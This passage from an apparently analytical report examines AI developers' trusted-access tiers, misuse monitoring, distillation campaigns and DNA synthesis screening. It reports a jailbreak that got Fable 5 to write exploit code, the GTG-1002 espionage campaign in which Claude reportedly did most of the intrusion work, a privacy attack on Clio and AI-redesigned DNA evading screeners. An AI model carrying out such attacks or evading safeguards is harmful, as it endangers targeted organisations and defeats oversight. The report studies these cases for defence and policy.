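- With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. With no safeguards at all, its success rate was 67.6%.

OpenAI found a similarly large gap between its tiers when it tested requests for advanced work, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack. According to *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of these requests for the public and 2.0% for Blue customers. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which is for Red customers, completed 95.0%.

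A fraudster who got into one of the lower tiers would therefore gain fairly little help with an attack. One who got into a red-team tier would face almost no technical barrier on tasks like these, so safety there depends on vetting and later monitoring. Anthropic says its results make it confident that it can share advanced abilities safely. The results are good evidence that the safeguards distinguish between tiers, but they don't measure how often the wrong customer gets approved. Researchers would have to apply under false identities to measure that, as Findley and colleagues did with the firms that set up companies.

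### What the developers record

Anthropic requires customers in its programme to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. It plans to let eligible companies store this data in cloud systems they control. Until then, it exempts organisations it has already approved to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 with zero data retention, which means that it does not keep their conversations.

OpenAI handles data retention separately from trusted access. A customer that wants to use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention must set up a system called Private Safety Processing and connect from network addresses that OpenAI has approved. Reduced refusals are off by default, and an administrator has to turn them on for particular staff or projects.

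Records of customers' conversations with a model help its developer catch misuse, but they are also sensitive. A security team's conversations may list flaws it hasn't fixed yet, which would be very useful to a thief. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has access to Anthropic's Mythos model but is testing it only on small datasets. A senior official told The Indian Express (*Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*) that the agency is wary of sending government data to a system it has little control over. So the customers with the most important systems to protect may be the most reluctant to use the model fully.

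### A similar scheme in biology

Anthropic also announced a Life Sciences Verification Program in September, alongside Mythos 5.1. According to Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, it offers more permissive safeguards to vetted people and organisations whose work the biology restrictions affect.

Vetting users is probably harder in biology than in cybersecurity. Security testers can show that they own a network or have the owner's permission to attack it. Biologists can show that they work at a university with a suitable laboratory, but no one's permission can make research on a dangerous virus safe, so the developer has to judge the project itself, which takes expertise it may not have.

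### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

The suspension that Willison recorded came three days after the model's launch. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify several vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Anthropic had to cut off access for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States.

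The jailbreak prompted the order, which restricted foreigners' access. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone worldwide. The order also went further than the abandoned export control on model weights, because it restricted the use of models whose weights customers never receive.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations, more than 100 of them according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Four days later it lifted the controls on Fable 5, which returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

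The usual checks would not have been enough to comply with the order selectively. A French engineer living in Boston has an American address, phone number and bank card. To distinguish her from her American colleagues, Anthropic would have needed proof of nationality from every user, which would have been expensive and intrusive.

### Users the developer doesn't know

Many people use a model through a company other than its developer. Cloud marketplaces such as Amazon Bedrock sell access to models from several developers, and thousands of other companies build models into their own products. The developer may then see only the intermediary's account.

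Cloud marketplaces can be fairly safe if the developer, rather than the cloud provider, decides which customers get access. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that US public bodies can now use Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's government cloud, but only after passing Anthropic's verification. OpenAI likewise has to approve customers who want to use its cybersecurity models through Amazon's Bedrock.

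It is harder for a model developer to screen people who use its model through another company's app. Suppose a coding app has 50,000 users and sends all their requests through one account. If 20 suspicious requests arrive in a day, the developer can't tell whether they came from one person or 20, and closing the account would also cut off tens of thousands of innocent people. The developer can ask the app's operator to attach a code to each user's requests, so that it can link requests from the same user without learning the user's name. But if the operator doesn't check its users, a banned user can sign up again and get a new code.

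OpenAI avoids most of this problem in its trusted-access tiers by forbidding customers to resell access or build it into products for outsiders. The contract on its application page for Trusted Access for Cyber gives the customer several duties, some of which OpenAI can check much better than others.

| The customer's duty | How OpenAI can check | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Give accurate information and report changes | ID check and follow-up questions | A new owner that nobody mentions |
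| Give access only to its own staff who need it | Approved accounts, projects and, for GPT-6 Cyber, network addresses | An employee who passes on outsiders' questions |
| Use the model only for authorised defensive work | Monitoring of requests | Whether the owner of a target agreed to the test |
| Report suspected misuse | Comparison with OpenAI's own monitoring | Misuse that neither side notices |
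| Cover third parties' claims if someone misuses its access | A claim under the contract | A customer with no money |

OpenAI can also suspend a customer without a refund. This gives an established security company a strong reason to supervise its staff, but a shell company has much less to lose.

A public statement by Data Ingenious, an Indian software company, shows how little outsiders can tell about these arrangements. In November its chief executive wrote that Mythos 5.2 security was "now delivered to our customers". The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company plans to look for flaws in its own email and AI products. If so, its customers get safer software rather than access to Mythos. But the company did not say which tier it is in or which of its staff can use the model.

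OpenAI has a separate partner programme for security companies that want to offer these abilities to their customers. OpenAI reviews each applicant and helps it build safeguards into the product. This gives OpenAI more influence than a resale ban it can't fully enforce, but OpenAI still relies on its partners to know who their customers are.

### How much time the gates buy

None of these controls applies to an open-weight model. Someone who downloads the weights needs no account and can run the model without the developer's classifiers. Further training can also remove the model's tendency to refuse. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

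The Fable 5 case supports part of this complaint. Anthropic reported that every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration that had helped prompt the government's order. The models included Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the suspension did not keep that particular ability from anyone.

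Restricting who can use a hosted model matters more for abilities that only the best models have. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by about four months. If a new hacking ability follows that pattern, even perfect restrictions would keep it from attackers for only about 17 weeks. A red team that waits three weeks for approval would have about 14 weeks to use the ability before attackers get it.

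Defenders can find many vulnerabilities in that time. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. But unwire.hk notes that Anthropic has not published what share of them have been fixed. A flaw found in June but left unfixed until December may give attackers a way in once they have a comparable model.

The four-month figure is an average, and hacking ability may spread faster or more slowly than other abilities. Distillation could shorten the delay, while export controls on chips could lengthen it. Attackers also need enough computing power to run a large model.

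Approved defenders stay ahead of attackers as long as closed models keep improving. Attackers eventually get this year's abilities, but by then the defenders have something better. This helps organisations that can install a fix within weeks, such as large cloud companies, more than it helps a hospital that needs a year to replace old software.

### Who decides who may work on defence

The main argument for trusted access is that the alternatives are worse. If a developer released Mythos to everyone, criminals would get it on the same day as banks. If it released Mythos to nobody, the software flaws that Mythos can find would still be there when somebody less careful built a similar model. Delaying criminals' access by even a few months can prevent serious harm if defenders use the time to fix those flaws.

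But it also gives a few companies a lot of power over a profession. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models is now a source of competitive advantage in cybersecurity, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. A security firm that a developer rejects may lose clients to an approved competitor. Independent researchers are at a particular disadvantage, because neither company lets individuals apply for its red-team tier.

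Project Glasswing had no Indian members at first. The Tech Portal reports that Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, complained to Anthropic in a letter, arguing that its members maintain code used around the world. In June, Anthropic expanded the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including India. That helped, but the Indian companies had to lobby for access because they had no right to a decision or an appeal.

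The US government also takes part in these decisions. It chose when Mythos 5 could return in June, and it helps review applicants for Anthropic's top tier. This may reassure Americans who don't want a company deciding alone who can test the power grid, but it is less reassuring abroad. The Indian Express cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations. A foreign government could reasonably wonder whether applicants are "trusted" because they are careful with the technology or merely because they are friendly to Washington.

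Published criteria, deadlines and an appeal to someone outside the company would make the system fairer without opening it to everyone. They would also help to correct the developer's incentive to refuse applicants too readily. A developer that approves an attacker may face a scandal and new regulation, but if it wrongly refuses a small hospital's security contractor, most of the harm falls on the hospital. The developer does lose a sale, and Fortune reports that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, but the prospect of revenue gives it more reason to approve a large customer than a small one.

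## Detecting misuse and false accounts on hosted models

A fraudster who gets past a developer's identity check still has to send requests to the model. By monitoring these requests, the developer may discover that a customer lied about who they were or what they wanted.

### From one request to a network of accounts

Monitoring usually starts with classifiers that score each request for signs of harm. The provider can block the most dangerous requests immediately. It adds up weaker signals for each account over days or weeks, then looks for links between accounts, such as a shared payment method or the same prompts arriving at the same times. Staff review the most suspicious groups of accounts. The provider can then limit them, demand proof of identity, ban them or report them to other companies and the authorities.

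Gizmodo quotes OpenAI as saying it focuses on patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions". Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) illustrates why with a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. An honest analyst might write this, but if tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, somebody is probably collecting the answers to train another model.

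Some frauds can be hard to recognize from a single conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles and talk to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and nothing in it showed that the other person thought they were talking to a human.

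Weak signals can add up to strong evidence. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to a network that copies a model's answers. Compared with ordinary accounts, those in the network are 100 times as likely to share a payment card with many others, 50 times as likely to work in step with them and 20 times as likely to send one narrow type of prompt all day. (These figures are invented.) If the signals are independent, the odds that an account with all three belongs to the network are

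1/10,000 × 100 × 50 × 20 = 10,

or 10 to 1, which is a probability of about 91%. Any one of the signals alone would leave the probability at 1% or less.

The signals often occur together for innocent reasons. Twenty employees of an insurance company may share a company card, start work at nine and use the same template for every claim. A provider that treated these as three independent pieces of evidence might ban the whole office, which is a good reason to have a person review the accounts first.

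### The distillation campaigns of February 2026

Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when another company does it covertly, without permission and on an industrial scale. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get Claude's replies to more than 16 million requests.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought | Evidence Anthropic cites |
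|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, computer vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted its public product plans |

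Metadata is information about a request other than its content, such as when and where it was sent. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

The average account made about 670 exchanges. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying the campaigns lasted weeks to months. If an account made 670 exchanges over two months, it would average 11 a day, which would be unremarkable for a programmer. Some accounts must have been much busier, because Moonshot made its 3.4 million exchanges through only hundreds of accounts.

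The three companies had not replied to Fox News when it published. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Klein called the companies' gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but admitted that Anthropic could not measure them precisely.

Anthropic also has an interest in how people interpret the case. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the company has consistently supported export restrictions, and Anthropic says distillation strengthens the argument for them because large-scale extraction needs advanced chips. This is only partly convincing, because although the distiller needs chips to train its own model, Claude's answers come from chips that Anthropic pays for. The distiller gets some of the benefit of restricted computing power without buying or renting those chips.

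OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. This supports Anthropic's account of DeepSeek but adds little about Moonshot or MiniMax. Overall, the evidence of who ran the accounts seems fairly strong, but there is only weak evidence of how much the operators gained.

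### Larger campaigns later in the year

The February campaigns were soon overtaken. In September, Anthropic attributed much larger numbers of exchanges to Chinese developers, including two it had already accused.

| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
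| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign is the largest Anthropic has measured, at about nine times the February total. At its peak it made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged about 850 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. No individual uses a model at that rate, but a lawful company's software might.

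Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. One user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person to what the user thought was Moonshot's Kimi model. The upload reached Claude despite Anthropic's ban on users in China, so the user had unknowingly sent sensitive data to an American company.

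Account monitoring is less useful against a developer that buys its training data. SenseTime, another Chinese company, used transcripts of Claude conversations bought from data vendors. Anthropic can ban the reseller that recorded the conversations, but it cannot take back the transcripts.

### Bans, warnings and shared information

Banning accounts one at a time does little against a network that has spare accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a network so that it can act against all its accounts. When it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can demand proof of identity and ban accounts whose holders don't provide it.

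Anthropic has also tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the categories fraudsters had exploited most often. This makes sense, but students and small companies now face more checks because of what large companies did.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusations official. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad). The agencies claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

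Some of the details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the original R1. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have downloaded. These oddities don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason to be careful with the claim about strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much China's wider AI sector depends on distillation.

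The agencies advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions whose use is out of proportion to their price. They also want model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see, because a network that divides its requests among three developers may look small to each of them. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. But as with shared customer checks, one company's mistake could spread to the others.

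A more troubling recommendation is to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the stolen data is less useful. A lawful customer suspected by mistake may never find out that the answers are slightly worse, and may rely on them, whereas a customer who loses an account knows that something is wrong and can complain.

### The espionage campaign known as GTG-1002

Monitoring also uncovers customers who use a model to attack others. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, was using Claude to break into organisations' computers. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases.

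Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them. The campaign must have run for longer, since it was already under way when Anthropic noticed it. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic also notified affected organisations, shared its findings with governments and industry, and added new classifiers.

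The case was unusual because Claude did so much of the work by itself. Anthropic estimated its share at 80% to 90%, with people stepping in for the main decisions. Critics questioned how anyone outside the company could confirm this. AI CERTs, a certification company, mentions researchers who urged caution because there had been little independent validation. Security researchers also complained that Anthropic had not published technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders could look for.

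Anthropic's September 2026 report is better in this respect, at least for some cases. For the dating apps, it lists web domains and a network address that other companies can check against their own records. But such traces can confirm only that an operation existed, and an outsider would need to see the conversations to confirm how much of the work Claude did.

### What counts of banned accounts leave out

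Developers regularly publish threat reports that give examples of misuse and sometimes totals. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of these accounts were used to make malware or other offensive tools. OpenAI (2025) reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024.

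These counts don't show how common misuse is or how much of it the developers catch, because nobody knows how many offenders they missed. If Anthropic's 832 bans caught 80% of the accounts engaged in cyber misuse, there were 1,040 such accounts, but if they caught only 8%, there were 10,400. Rising counts are just as hard to interpret. DeepSeek's reported exchanges grew about 80-fold between Anthropic's two reports, which could reflect more distillation, better detection or both.

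The published cases are also a biased sample. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones. Offenders who get caught, like smugglers who end up in court, may also be unusually careless. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert influence operation whose members asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, which revealed how the operation worked. More careful operators would presumably have written those reports themselves.

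Outside tips offer a way to estimate what monitoring misses. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) explains that the company began investigating a scam network in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp. Suppose that a developer's own monitoring finds 600 bad accounts in a year, and outsiders report 100, of which monitoring had already found 30. Monitoring caught 30% of the accounts that outsiders knew about. If it caught 30% of all the others too, the total is about

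600 × 100 / 30 = 2,000.

Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. It assumes that the two sources are independent, but monitoring and outside tips are probably both more likely to catch careless offenders, so the true total is likely to be higher than the estimate. Even so, publishing the overlap between the two sources would be more informative than publishing another count of bans.

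Each developer also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use different models at different stages. The dating-app studio used Claude for the conversations and other companies' models for pictures and short replies. If developers do not share information, one operation could look like several minor cases.

### Confidential data and zero retention

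A provider has to keep some record of requests to find patterns across them. But many businesses insist on zero-retention contracts, and banks, hospitals and law firms often have legal duties that make any other arrangement difficult.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required conversations with its most capable models to be retained for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that staff cannot read these conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

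Customers objected, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that the requirement overrode zero-retention agreements companies had already negotiated. In August OpenAI promised to keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models and previewed Private Safety Processing, the system for vetted customers mentioned earlier. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal.

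*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes how Anthropic backed down from the requirement in September. Anthropic plans to offer an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would store the data in customers' own cloud accounts, protected by their own encryption keys. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, by Anthropic, explains that automated systems will search a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff can investigate.

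This should work well when an employee goes rogue or a thief steals the company's login details, because the company wants to know. It is much weaker when the customer is a front company, which would receive the warning that it had been caught and could ignore it. The arrangement therefore depends on Anthropic choosing eligible customers carefully. This is a concern because Anthropic lists abuse of zero retention among the ways researchers linked to hostile states have evaded its controls.

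The case against wider retention is still strong. A court or government might demand access to stored business conversations, which can also contain data about people who never consented, such as the Kimi users whose requests ended up with Anthropic. Retention may also help detection less than it seems to. Much of the evidence in the February case was metadata, which reveals little about a conversation's content. OpenAI describes zero retention as excluding customer content from its abuse-monitoring logs, so it could still keep other records. Providers could probably link many false accounts using only payments, addresses and timing, though content matters more for judging what a real customer is doing.

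### Summaries in place of conversations

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, is an attempt to learn from conversations without having staff read them. It works in four steps:

1. A small AI model describes each conversation briefly, leaving out names and other identifying details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions and discards groups with too few conversations or users.
3. A larger model writes a summary of each remaining group.
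4. Another model scores each summary for privacy, from 1 to 5. A score of 3 or more is acceptable.

Tamkin and colleagues (2024) reported that their system, Clio, recovered the known topics of nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations with 94% accuracy. This is a good result for sorting conversations by topic, but it doesn't measure how well Clio detects misuse. Clio discards groups of conversations that are too small, so it may miss one person planning an attack. It is better suited to finding a network of accounts that all do the same thing.

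Clio's privacy protection is also imperfect. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio using synthetic medical conversations. The simulated attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data. By reading Clio's summaries, the attacker recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and was almost never wrong when claiming to have found it. The attack worked on fewer conversations when the dataset was larger, and the researchers did not try it on Anthropic's live system.

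In August 2026 Anthropic began a pilot that let outside researchers study Claude's use through Clio. It commissioned a privacy audit, in which testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider that an outside researcher, or someone they know, could plant conversations before the researcher reads the results. Anthropic is exploring better filters and tighter access, but Annamalai and colleagues doubt that these will be enough without a mathematical guarantee of privacy, which some rival systems offer.

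### The case for independent audits

Developers currently assess their own monitoring. They decide what counts as misuse, which cases to publish and whether a ban was fair. An independent auditor could measure what threat reports leave out. For instance, it could open 200 accounts under false identities, use them to imitate known kinds of misuse without causing harm, and count how many the developer finds. If the developer found 120, its detection rate for those kinds of misuse would be about 60%. The auditor could also review a random sample of bans to estimate how many innocent customers lost their accounts, and check access logs for staff reading more than they were supposed to.

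Auditors would still learn little from such a test about kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of. An auditor with access to conversations could also leak them, and a detailed public report could help offenders avoid detection. Auditors can reduce both risks by using planted accounts where possible and publishing the detection rates without the detection rules. But the people running the planted accounts would need to be as careful as real offenders, or the measured detection rates would be too high.

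## Screening orders for synthetic DNA and access to biological design tools

To do harm with dangerous biological advice from an AI model, a user has to make something physical. The starting material may be synthetic DNA, which companies make to order. A customer uploads a genetic sequence and receives the molecule by post. The supplier is often the last company that can examine the design before the DNA is made.

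*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces concern about synthetic DNA to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Within a few years, companies began to screen orders voluntarily. Many people can design a DNA sequence but far fewer companies can make it, as is the case with advanced chips. But DNA, unlike a chip, is easy to copy once someone has it, so the supplier has only one chance to stop a dangerous order.

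### What happens to an order

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how his company and others like it screen orders for synthetic DNA. The supplier compares the ordered sequence with databases of sequences of concern, meaning DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and checks who the customer is. If the sequence matches, a specialist judges whether the match is a real danger, and the supplier looks into the customer's institution and the intended use. The supplier then fills or refuses the order, and may report the customer to the authorities.

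Suppose two customers order the same gene from a dangerous virus. The first is a vaccine researcher at a university, whose biosafety officer confirms the project. The second gives a home address and the name of a company formed last month. A supplier that checked only the sequence would have to refuse both orders or fill both, because the sequences are identical.

A customer check alone would miss trusted insiders. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recalls the anthrax letters of 2001, which caused 22 infections and five deaths in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, though he died before any trial. That case did not involve synthetic DNA, but a scientist in such a post would pass almost any check of his employer. A sequence match gives the supplier a reason to ask about the project as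 well as the customer.

A specialist needs to review matches because harmless organisms share much of their DNA with dangerous relatives, so many matches don't indicate a threat. Screening may also be missing dangerous sequences more often. Gammack warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but keeps a dangerous function. In computer-based tests reported by Hindustan Times, some AI-redesigned sequences got past screening software, and the screening companies issued fixes before the study was published.

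### From promises to conditions on funding

The main industry body is the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen both sequences and customers. According to a 2024 podcast transcript on Podchaser, its members make up about 80% of the industry, but the commitment is voluntary and not all companies comply. The share of orders that are properly screened may be quite different, because the 80% counts companies that have promised to screen. Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays some orders, so a provider that skips it may win customers from those that screen.

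In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which required recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that followed its screening rules. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) estimates that the government funds about 75% of US life-sciences research, so the requirement reached most of the market.

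A supplier could qualify under the White House framework for nucleic acid screening by declaring that it complied. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* is typical. It states that the company follows the framework and promises to update the statement if that changes. A buyer learns nothing from this about how well the screening works. The advocacy group ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) asked for audits and for tests in which people pose as dangerous customers. Rutgers University strongly recommended that its researchers buy from consortium members.

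The duty to attest began on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, and the replacement came 15 months after the order's deadline. In the meantime, suppliers were unsure what to prepare for. Under the 2024 framework, the definition of dangerous sequences was due to widen on 13 October 2026 to cover what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, complained 11 days before that date that the promised guidance had still not appeared.

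### The rules in December 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. (Nucleic acids are DNA and its chemical relative RNA.) *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that recipients of federal life-sciences funding will have to buy from "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, suppliers must send orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, and must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

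NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test screeners and suppliers by posing as an attacker. Screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so a supplier cannot hide a flagged order to keep a customer.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Policy | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding and, through them, suppliers that want their business | Issued; in full force from October 2027 | Loss of funding, up to five years without eligibility, possible fraud claims |
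| S. 3741, the Senate bill | Companies that sell synthetic DNA, whoever the customer is | Not passed | Up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations |
| UK screening guidance of 2024 | Nobody; it advises suppliers and users | In use, voluntary | None |
| European Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | Would cover suppliers to the EU market | A proposal until the European Parliament and member states adopt it | Depends on the final text |

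The figures for the Senate bill come from its text as quoted in Fleetwood's *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*, a newsletter article that opposes the bill. Those amounts are much smaller than the funding penalty. A hypothetical university receiving $300 million a year in federal research money would lose $1.5 billion over five years, 2,000 times the bill's maximum for an organisation. NTI notes that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. That risk gives universities a strong reason to control purchasing, though an agency may hesitate to impose such a large penalty over one careless order.

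The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves only these customers can ignore it, and one that also serves customers the policy covers may screen everyone but doesn't have to. A future administration can also rewrite the policy without Congress's approval.

NIST's duties depend on available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly, according to a *Science* news story relayed in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026).

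### Making screening mandatory

Congress could close the gap for private customers. S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. A second bill, H.R. 10197, is before the House. Both will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, and NTI is already looking to the next Congress to merge them into one law.

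Mandatory screening and recordkeeping have unusually broad support. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the signatories of a June 2026 open letter calling for both. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) also lists leaders of American DNA manufacturers. FAI was one of the letter's organisers. The manufacturers have a commercial reason as well as a public-spirited one, because a binding rule removes the advantage of competitors that don't screen. AI companies may also prefer screening by DNA suppliers to tighter limits on their own models, although the two can work together.

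Fleetwood objects that the government would gain control over the same sequences that scientists need for vaccines. The bill requires screening rather than a ban, but the concern has some basis because whoever decides what goes on the list and how quickly reviewers must respond could delay urgent work in an outbreak. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, raises a different danger, regulatory capture, in which an industry dominates the agency that regulates it.

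Hopkins argues that a US law could spread screening to other countries, because foreign suppliers would have to screen orders to sell to American buyers. This should work for large exporters. But the law would not bind foreign suppliers that sell only outside the US, and it would give them little reason to screen if they don't want American customers.

### How much a partial system would catch

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work in this area. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to screen orders and customers, and 90% of providers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened and 90% of those would catch a particular dangerous order, a provider chosen at random would have a 72% chance of stopping it (0.8 × 0.9).

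The other 28% is a large gap if a refused buyer can go elsewhere, since such a buyer would need fewer than four attempts on average to succeed. It matters much less if the first refusal leads to a report and an investigation, because the buyer then has about one attempt. Reporting refusals to the FBI may therefore improve safety as much as better software would, but only if investigators act on the reports quickly, and nobody has shown that they can.

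Monrad and colleagues also want "strategic ambiguity", meaning that bad actors should not be able to tell which providers might let an order through. The new US policy works against this because the government will publish a list of Adherent Suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Grant recipients need the list to know which suppliers they may use, but it also helps bad actors narrow down which suppliers are unverified. Mandatory screening for all suppliers would largely remove this problem.

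### Orders that no single supplier sees whole

A customer can divide a DNA design among several suppliers so that each sees only a part. A tenant who rents computing power from ten data centres poses the same difficulty, but divided DNA orders are harder to judge because honest researchers also place them, for instance to get a better price or because one supplier can't make a difficult piece. In the *Science* story, Kevin Esvelt of MIT criticises the policy for requiring screening only from 50 nucleotides upwards. Monrad and colleagues agree that technical advances have made screening gene-length orders insufficient on its own.

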